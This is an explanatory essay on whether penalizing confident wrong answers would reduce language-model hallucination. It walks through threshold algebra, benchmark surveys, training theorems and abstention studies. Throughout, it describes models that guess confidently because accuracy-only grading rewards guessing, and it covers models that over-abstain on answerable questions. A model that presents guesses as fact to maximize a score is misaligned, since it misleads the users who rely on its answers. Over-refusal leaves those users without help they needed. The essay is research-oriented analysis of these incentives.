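# Would penalizing confident errors make language models hallucinate less, or only make them less helpful?

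## What does it mean to penalize a confident error?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make fluent, specific statements that are false. In November 2025 four researchers asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report these replies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, and count all three as wrong. A diagram in the article shows "Production Guild of Great Britain", apparently as the right answer.

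A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. The PGGB replies are also confident errors, meaning wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. ChatGPT did say that the meaning depends on context, but that is doubt about which meaning the user wants, not about whether the expansion exists. None of the three chatbots abstained, which would have meant declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

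Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to the way developers test their models. Most tests use accuracy-only grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. They also prove that the first stage of training creates statistical pressure towards false statements even when the training text contains no errors, but their proposed remedy is to change the tests. Graders would subtract points for wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the question.

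### Why guessing wins when only accuracy counts

OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the incentive to guess with birthdays. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date, but it is certain to score zero if it says "I don't know". Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses can expect two or three correct answers. It finishes ahead of a model that abstains because its 997 or so wrong answers aren't penalized.

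The same holds for any question, however small the chance of success. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the set of plausible responses is finite and that at least one response other than an abstention is correct. Whatever the test-taker believes about which response is correct, it must then give at least one of them a probability above zero. That response has a higher expected score than any abstention, so abstaining is never the best choice. The original preprint calls the proof trivial. The proof shows what maximizes the expected score, but not whether a given model does it.

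Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. Coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, was about 97% for o4-mini and 37% for GPT-5-mini. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but its error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) is nearly four times as high. OpenAI's post reports an earlier run with somewhat different figures and the same pattern.

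### From a penalty to a threshold

Let L be the error penalty: the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and abstention earns 0. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0. Answering pays only when the expression is greater than zero, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. An examiner who chooses t first can calculate the matching penalty as L = t/(1 − t).

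A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The table shows the average score for an answer at each setting.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if p = 0.60 | Expected score if p = 0.80 | Expected score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
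| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving when an error costs 1 or 3 points. When an error costs 9, the model should keep it back. (Readers who consult the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, will find a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold. That is a slip. The preprint's own formula gives 3, and the Nature article uses 3.)

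An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. Answering then earns p on average, so the model should answer when p exceeds t, as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the penalty scheme, in which a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in most of their experiments because they find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small check with the penalty wording suggested similar results.

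Neither scheme can single out guesses, which is an old complaint about exams. The 2014 Math with Bad Drawings blog post *the lesson i learned from hating on the sats guessing policy* objects to the phrase "guessing penalty" on the SAT, the American university admissions test, because the grader sees only right and wrong answers and cannot tell logic from luck. Likewise, a language model loses as many points for a firmly held misconception as for a blind guess. A tentative wrong answer ("I would guess 1912") also has no separate category. OpenAI's post calls for partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, but the scoring formula in the Nature article covers only correct answers, errors and abstentions, a simplification the article acknowledges.

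The derivation also assumes that the model knows p, but in practice a model has at best an estimate of its chance of being right. That estimate can fail in two ways. It can be poorly calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model whose estimates are too low will over-abstain, declining questions that it would have answered correctly often enough to justify answering. The estimate can also discriminate poorly, meaning that it doesn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones well, whatever its average level. A model that assigns 60% to every answer and gets 60% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip.

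With L = 1, the SimpleQA figures above give GPT-5-mini a score of about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. This reverses their ranking, as would any penalty above roughly a twelfth of a point. But both models score below a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, which would get zero. Such a program is useless, so a penalized score should be reported with accuracy or coverage. The score is also a harsh way to judge these two models, since nobody had told either of them that errors would lose points.

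### Open and closed rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. They call a question open rubric if it is clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions count towards the score, and closed rubric if it is not. As an example, they suggest ending each question with an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold t, followed by the points for a mistake, a correct answer and "I don't know". For t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess, as if taking an exam.

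There are two reasons to state the penalty in the question. First, the harm from an error depends on the setting. A made-up acronym does little harm, while an overestimate of how much weight an elevator can carry could do a great deal. No single value of L suits both, and developers would struggle to agree on one. Second, a hidden penalty makes models hard to compare, because a model that often abstains will do best under a high L and one that rarely abstains will do best under a low L, and neither is better in general. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical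 confidence.

Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that an instruction can change how often a model answers. When Kalai and colleagues told it that there was no penalty and that it should guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. It is easier to make a cautious model guess than to make a bold one hold back its weaker answers, which requires judging which answers are sound. That judgment matters in another of their experiments, where they told four frontier models about penalties of up to 9 for an error.

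The paper acknowledges that closed-rubric tests are closer to ordinary use than open-rubric tests, since people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions to a chatbot. A model could follow every stated threshold in a test and still present guesses as fact when the user states none.

### Three places for a penalty

The same number L can enter at three different points, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

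On a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, a grader subtracts L after the model has answered. This doesn't change any answer that an existing model gives. It can have an effect only by influencing developers, who look at benchmark scores when they choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release.

The penalty can be written as an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user or tester sends to the model. The instruction can change an existing model's answers without retraining, but only while it is in the prompt and only as far as the model can act on it.

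A penalty in the training reward changes the model itself. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If wrong answers score −L during this stage, the model could become more cautious, or even too cautious, with every user, including those who never mention a threshold.

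The preprint and the Nature article propose putting the penalty in the benchmark score and the prompt, usually together. Putting it in the training reward as well is an inference from their argument, though a natural one, since developers who want a good score on a penalized test have reason to train for it. Vempala, a coauthor, comes close to drawing this inference in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk named after the preprint. He suggests that post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, "should penalize errors more" than "I don't know". But the scheme he then describes, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error, is his answer to a complaint about evaluations, and he offers no training experiment.

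### From Chow's rule to the Nature article

The threshold dates back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and showed how the system's error and rejection rates depend on each other. Researchers now call this Chow's rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field that grew from it, explains that the rule assigns the smallest penalty to a correct prediction, a larger one to a rejection, and the largest to an error.

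If a correct prediction has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, then a prediction with probability p of being correct has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore predict only when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the system should predict only above 80%. This is equivalent to deducting 4 points for an error on an exam where a correct answer earns 1 point and a blank earns 0. Accuracy-only grading treats a rejection the same as an error, which means c = 1. The threshold then falls to zero, and the system should never reject.

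The worked case in the 2020 paper also implies that a language model needs to estimate correctly only whether p is above or below the threshold of 0.8. Whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. This is a weaker requirement than good calibration at every level of confidence, though it may still be more than a model can meet.

Human exams have long used negative marking. The preprint lists the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. The old SAT gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. With L = 1/4 the threshold is 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among five options. Blind guessing therefore neither gained nor lost points on average, and a student who could rule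 out even one option did better to guess. Inside Higher Ed described students playing strategy games over when they had eliminated enough options. In March 2014 the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced a redesign that dropped the deduction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014). The thresholds that Kalai and colleagues have in mind for language models, 50% to 90%, are much higher than the old SAT's.

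The preprint appeared on 4 September 2025, OpenAI's blog post followed a day later, and Nature published the peer-reviewed article on 22 April 2026. By then Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had used a "net score" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a penalty of 1 in the terms used here. The paper does not claim to have invented error penalties. Stating them in the prompt was not entirely new either, and the preprint credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with an earlier use of prompts that spell out the risk. The paper's contribution is to argue that the penalties should be added to well-known benchmarks. It argues that special tests for hallucination already exist but have had little effect because developers care more about those benchmarks.

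### How the main benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To see how common accuracy-only grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests. The other two each use a single test. SWE-bench asks models to repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Counting overlapping tests once, the four leaderboards covered ten benchmarks.

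Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics competitions, and the SWE-bench repairs, where admitting uncertainty counts as a failure, just like a broken repair. The tenth, WildBench, gives minimal credit. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" may therefore score lower than one that contains a hallucination.

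The survey's ten benchmarks are a small, hand-picked sample. Its data on HELM and Humanity's Last Exam date from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped being updated that year. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which count "I don't know" as a correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error alongside accuracy. The survey is good evidence about the headline scores developers were advertising at the time, which is what the argument needs, but it cannot show how much those scores shaped any particular model.

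According to the article's declaration of interests, three of its four authors are or were employees of OpenAI, whose models these leaderboards rank. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, declares no competing interest. Anyone can check the algebra of the threshold, but choosing the benchmarks and examples required judgment.

Critics can raise four objections to the proposal. First, many hallucinations are not guesses, so a penalty that discourages guessing would not prevent them. Second, models estimate their own chance of being right poorly, so a stated threshold would not separate good answers from bad ones. Third, a penalty strict enough to prevent many errors would also suppress many correct answers that would have helped users. Fourth, users and vendors prefer confident answers, so a model that often says "I don't know" would be hard to sell however well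 it scored.

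## Do hallucinations come from guessing, or from causes that a penalty cannot reach?

The objection that many hallucinations are not guesses is hard to judge until "guessing" is defined, because saying that a language model guesses can mean two different things.

The claim that hallucinations come from guessing can mean two things. One is that a model has some internal sign that its answer is unreliable, such as a nearly even split between several dates, and gives one of them anyway. The other is that developers may have selected models that guess, by keeping the versions that score best under accuracy-only grading. This selection can produce a model that always answers, even if nothing inside it distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

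The effect of a penalty depends on whether the model has a usable internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and has no such sign. Developers who face a penalty can make it abstain more often, but it will drop right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If it answers only half the questions, it will make about 20 errors instead of 40 and give about 30 correct answers instead of 60. A model with a usable sign of doubt could drop mostly errors. So the objection is to the claim that models have such a sign.

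An experiment in the Nature article gives a rough idea of how many errors change when a model is asked the same question again. A blind guess at a date will usually change from one attempt to the next, while a firmly learned false belief should stay the same. Kalai and colleagues had each of four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the reply became "I don't know". The reported scores imply that the error rate fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, but only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The check also removed some correct answers.

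For three of the four models, about two-thirds of the errors disappeared when the answer had to be repeatable. Some of the remaining errors may also be guesses, since a model that leans towards one wrong date will often give it twice. But SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts, where guessing is an obvious source of error. The proportion could be quite different for reasoning errors.

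### Why the first stage of training produces errors

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues connect writing answers to the seemingly easier task of sorting proposed answers into valid and invalid ones. They use this connection to explain why a base model makes errors even when its training text has none.

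Imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without any further training. It counts a response as valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to responses above the cutoff and their actual share of the training text. If the last two terms are small and a model sorts 10% of the items wrongly, at least about 20% of its output will be wrong.

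The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the sorting test. A model can accept an error as valid. Each particular error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability is above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so the model writes that error at least twice as often as the test contains it. A model can also reject a valid response by giving it too little probability. If δ is small, the model's total probability for all the responses below the cutoff must roughly match their share of the training text. The valid responses below the cutoff are few, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can't account for all of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

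A further theorem applies this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a million of them doesn't help to predict the next one. Let sr be the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the data. This turns out to be a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that the data never gave, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With N training examples, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

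err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. That round figure needs a great deal of data. With a million examples the third term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With a hundred million it is about 18%. The result also fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats every capital many times.

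Both theorems are informative only when δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a weak form of calibration. It concerns how closely the model's probabilities match the training text, not whether the confidence it states to a user is reliable. They give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the responses above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining pushes towards such improvements. Later training has other goals, and they write that models which have been through it "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

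In the supplement to the article, Kalai and colleagues construct a simple learner that memorizes every answer in its training data. If a question's answer was not in that data, the learner abstains at the rate found in the training text for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random, so all its hallucinations are blind guesses. Its δ is zero and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the theorem can't be made much stronger.

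If the learner instead abstains on every question whose answer it hasn't seen, its errors drop to zero. Its δ rises to about the singleton rate, because it abstains more often than the training text does, and the inequality still holds. The theorem therefore constrains models that imitate their training text faithfully, and a penalty applied in later training is one way to move a model away from imitation. Unlike real models, however, the learner keeps an exact list of what it has seen. The theorems don't establish whether a neural network has anything comparable.

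### Testing the theory on small models

Some experimental evidence supports the link between one-off facts and hallucination. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026), Miao and Kearns varied how often each fact appeared in the training data and counted the false statements the resulting models generated.

Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows a rate below 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, from the share of facts seen only once.

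Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucinations by deliberately miscalibrating a model through repeated training examples. In the smaller T5 model, with about 28% of facts seen once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The same late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, but repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10%.

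These results support the theory's account of where errors come from, in settings built to match its assumptions. They don't test a penalty, because the models learned only to produce facts, not to abstain. The check also isn't fully independent. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of two of the theorem's authors, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. It also thanks both of them for discussions.

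### Errors that are not guesses

Several causes of hallucination may leave the model confident enough in a wrong answer to clear the threshold for answering. A penalty stated in the prompt will do little about these errors. A penalty in the training reward could do more, because training can change the model's confidence or how it arrives at an answer.

**Poor representation.** Some models are badly built for the task. Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so they don't receive the letters inside a word directly. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain mistakes such as counting three Ls in "SPELL". They also prove a result about trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict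 the next word. It therefore makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and must be wrong at least half the time.

No penalty could teach a trigram model to choose correctly between the two completions. But the proof assumes that one of them is the only valid response. If the model could abstain, it could avoid every error by never answering. A penalty could also reduce a modern model's letter-counting errors, since they occur on a recognizable type of question. Training could teach the model to abstain on such questions or, better, to spell the word out before counting.

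Poor representation may also explain made-up references. Authors and publishers mention a book or article in many places, so few of these facts should appear only once in the training data, yet language models have often invented citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't guarantee few hallucinations.

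**False beliefs learned from data.** The theorems assume training text without errors, but real text contains mistakes, contradictions and outdated claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists noise, with error rates of 2 to 3%, among the data problems that lead to hallucination. If many sources repeat the same false claim, a model may give it a probability of 95%. An instruction to answer only above 90% confidence won't stop the model from stating that claim.

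Training with a penalty could correct this claim if it appeared among the training questions, but ordinary accuracy rewards would correct it too. Neither would fix a misconception that nobody had tested. A penalty is more promising for out-of-date facts because they occur in recognizable kinds of questions. A model could learn that questions about current office-holders or prices are risky, even without learning which of its answers are out of date.

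**Learned associations can override the question.** A model can have the facts it needs and still give the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there, presumably because text about short distances usually recommends it.

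Hu and colleagues built two sets of questions around traps like this. In one, a short biography fits two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out, and the model must pick the other. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, which is good evidence that ignorance wasn't the only problem. The other set contains 500 everyday choices with a tempting wrong option. The Gemini model got 3.6% wrong, the GPT model 8.8%, the Claude model 16.2% and the DeepSeek model 36.4%. Both sets were designed to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models err in ordinary use.

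Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which the answer is determined by whichever of two associations is more common in the training text. They assume that the rest of the question does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. That is close to assuming the result, so most of the support for their explanation comes from the experiments.

A penalty is poorly suited to errors that come from shortcuts. One mathematical model of these errors assumes that the shortcut produces its answer with at least as much confidence as the correct route does. If so, a stated confidence threshold would rarely make a language model abstain. Abstaining would also be disappointing, because the language model could have found the right answer. Accuracy-only grading already rewards the developer for fixing such mistakes. A penalty of L points per error strengthens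 that incentive by raising the gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one from 1 point to 1 + L.

A model may also answer because it recognizes a name. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies that found circuits, groups of internal components that together perform some function, for recognizing entities such as people. Those studies traced hallucinations to misfires in these circuits. A misfire could happen if the name is common enough in the training text to trigger recognition, but the fact the user wants is missing.

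If recognizing a name raises the model's estimate of its chance of being right, a threshold in the prompt will fail for the same reason as with false beliefs. But this fault is general, so a training penalty might correct it. A model that lost points for wrong answers about many half-familiar people could learn that recognizing a name isn't enough reason to answer. Experiments would have to test whether it applies that lesson to names outside its training questions.

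### A signal that does not always stop the answer

The claim that models guess despite internal signs of doubt needs evidence from inside the models. Nguyen and colleagues looked for it in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used three sets of questions. The first has no definite answers, and the second asks about passages that don't contain the answer. The third requires several steps of reasoning, and they had removed a supporting document from each question.

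Before a model begins its reply, it scores every word or word fragment that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues define the commit-abstain margin as the highest score among openings that lead to an answer minus the highest score among openings that lead to an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

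They then measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC depends only on how the margins rank, so adding the same number to every margin would leave it unchanged. The mean was 0.811, with a range from 0.640 to 0.913, so the answerable question had the higher margin in about four out of five random pairs. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

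This combination suggests, but doesn't prove, that models often fail to act on information they have. The margin is itself the model's decision, and it was positive for the 27% of unanswerable questions in dispute. Any score with an AUROC below 1 will misclassify some questions at any cutoff, and the model might have had no useful signal for the ones it missed.

Better evidence comes from the components that produce the margin. Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each component and looked for those that resisted being switched on or off. They found that typically about 5% of the components had most of the influence on whether the model answers or abstains, and they call this group the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the lean toward answering that has already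 built up.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the circuit's components separately. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. The circuit therefore contains information that the model loses when it adds the components together. This is the study's strongest support for the view that the model has a signal but fails to act on it.

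On average the models also abstained on 32% of the answerable questions, about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so they were not simply too eager to answer. The classifier cut abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7%. If the test contained equal numbers of the two kinds of question, as the averages suggest, the classifier still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Most of its gain came from answering more of the answerable questions.

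Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem when they amplified, by up to three times, the model components that favor abstaining. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A penalty that made models more cautious on all questions would probably have the same drawback. To do better, training would have to teach a model to use the information that the classifier found.

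The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the information needed for one, so it leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the PGGB replies. An internal sign that a question is unanswerable is different from a sign that the model's own answer is wrong.

### Must a language model answer?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object more radically, in *Incentives or Ontology?*, that the incentive argument misunderstands what language models are. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which continues text according to statistical patterns. In their view, a transformer has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer and no representation of its own ignorance. When the training text has little on a subject, they argue, the model produces something plausible anyway, and rewards can change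 the style of its output but not this process.

The claim about withholding is the weaker part of the argument. A transformer has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that an untrained model that always gave this answer would never state a falsehood, even though it knew nothing. A limit on what a model knows therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model must give a wrong answer. Real models can also withhold answers on a large scale, as GPT-5-mini did when it abstained on most SimpleQA questions.

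Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain, but they regard abstaining as one more learned pattern. They argue that a model abstains when a question is worded like those it learned to abstain on, and fails to abstain when those cues are missing. This claim is more serious because, if it is true, training a model to abstain will not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of questions it can't answer.

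The results from Nguyen and colleagues count against the strongest version of this objection, that ignorance leaves no trace in a transformer. If that were true, the commit-abstain margin should have had an AUROC near 0.5. One can still deny that the trace counts as knowledge or belief, but a penalty requires only a signal that is lower, on average, when the answer would be wrong. However, the signal in the study concerned unanswerable questions, so the results don't fully answer the objection for ordinary factual mistakes.

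Ackermann and Emanuilov also offer experimental evidence. They attached an external checker, which they call a Licensing Oracle, to a language model. The checker compares each proposed answer with a structured database and makes the model abstain if the answer fails the check. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed was correct. They report that models without the checker kept giving false answers even when prompting or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) had given them the option to abstain.

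The perfect score is expected, because the filter compares answers with a trusted database covering the same subject. It shows that external checking can work well where such a database exists. It doesn't show that incentives fail, which would require a comparison with a model trained to lose points for errors. The filter also replaces false answers with abstentions, which is the intended effect of a penalty.

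Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that incentives can eliminate hallucination, but they accept that incentives may reduce how often models guess. Their view is therefore largely compatible with a proposal meant only to make models hallucinate less.

Mohsin and colleagues present several proofs that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. One uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every program, so any model that always answers "yes" or "no" will be wrong on infinitely many programs. But the proof doesn't allow the model to answer "I don't know." With that option, a model might leave infinitely many questions unanswered without getting any wrong.

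Another of their proofs lists all possible models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output somewhere. It counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination. An abstention would count too, just as accuracy-only grading scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. These proofs show limits on how much a model can answer correctly, but those limits apply to honesty only if the model isn't allowed to abstain.

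### Does rewarding accuracy make models abstain less?

None of this establishes that accuracy rewards cause models to stop abstaining. The best direct evidence comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0, although the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

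Shi and colleagues tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number, before and after training that rewarded only accuracy. This training reduced refusals in all four models on all three test sets. On one set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The models had not refused very often before training, but most refused almost none of the questions afterwards.

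This before-and-after comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Every problem in the standard training set was meant to have an answer, so the models may have learned to always expect one because of the problems as much as the scoring. Training a second group on the same problems with a penalty for wrong answers would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include such a group.

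Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training set with unanswerable variants, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. On a test set of similar problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then refused 73% of the time, compared with 1% after standard training. A Llama model went from 0% to 75%. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30% to learn to refuse. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one small test.

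The retraining also raised the same Qwen model's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable factual questions outside mathematics, from 1% to 94%. This would count against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that learned abstention depends on familiar cues if the model had learned to recognize unanswerable factual questions, but it may have started refusing factual questions in general. The results can't distinguish between the two because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. The training data may also have encouraged some over-abstention, since two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that only about 87% met their standard for a correct modification.

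The experiment shows that the training reward can make a model abstain more or less often within a few hundred steps. It doesn't test the earlier claim in Kalai and colleagues' argument, that the scoring of public benchmarks affects which rewards and models developers choose. That claim rests on the incentives developers face and on examples such as the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

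## Is a model's confidence reliable enough for a stated threshold to work?

When a prompt states a penalty of 3 points for an error, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. To apply this threshold, the model needs confidence that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination) and that roughly matches how often it is right (calibration). It must also follow the threshold by answering when its confidence is above 75% and abstaining when it is below.

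Suppose a model faces 100 questions, with an 80% chance of being right on each of the 50 easier ones and a 20% chance on each of the 50 harder ones. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. If the model's confidence distinguishes the two halves, it can answer the easier half and skip the rest. It then gets 40 right and 10 wrong, which earns 40 − 30 = 10 points. If its confidence doesn't distinguish them, every answer looks like a 50% chance, and the best it can do is abstain on everything and score zero.

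Suppose the model ranks the two halves correctly but is overconfident, with 95% confidence on the easier questions and 80% on the harder ones. Both are above the 75% threshold, so it answers everything, gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and scores −100. Its discrimination is as good as before, so the whole loss comes from poor calibration.

How much overconfidence matters depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 80% but is right only 55% of the time. When L = 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, so the model answers and scores an average of 0.55 − 3(0.45) = −0.80 per question, much worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining. When L = 1, the threshold is 50%. The model's actual chance of being right is still above that, so answering is the better choice despite its overconfidence, with an average score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

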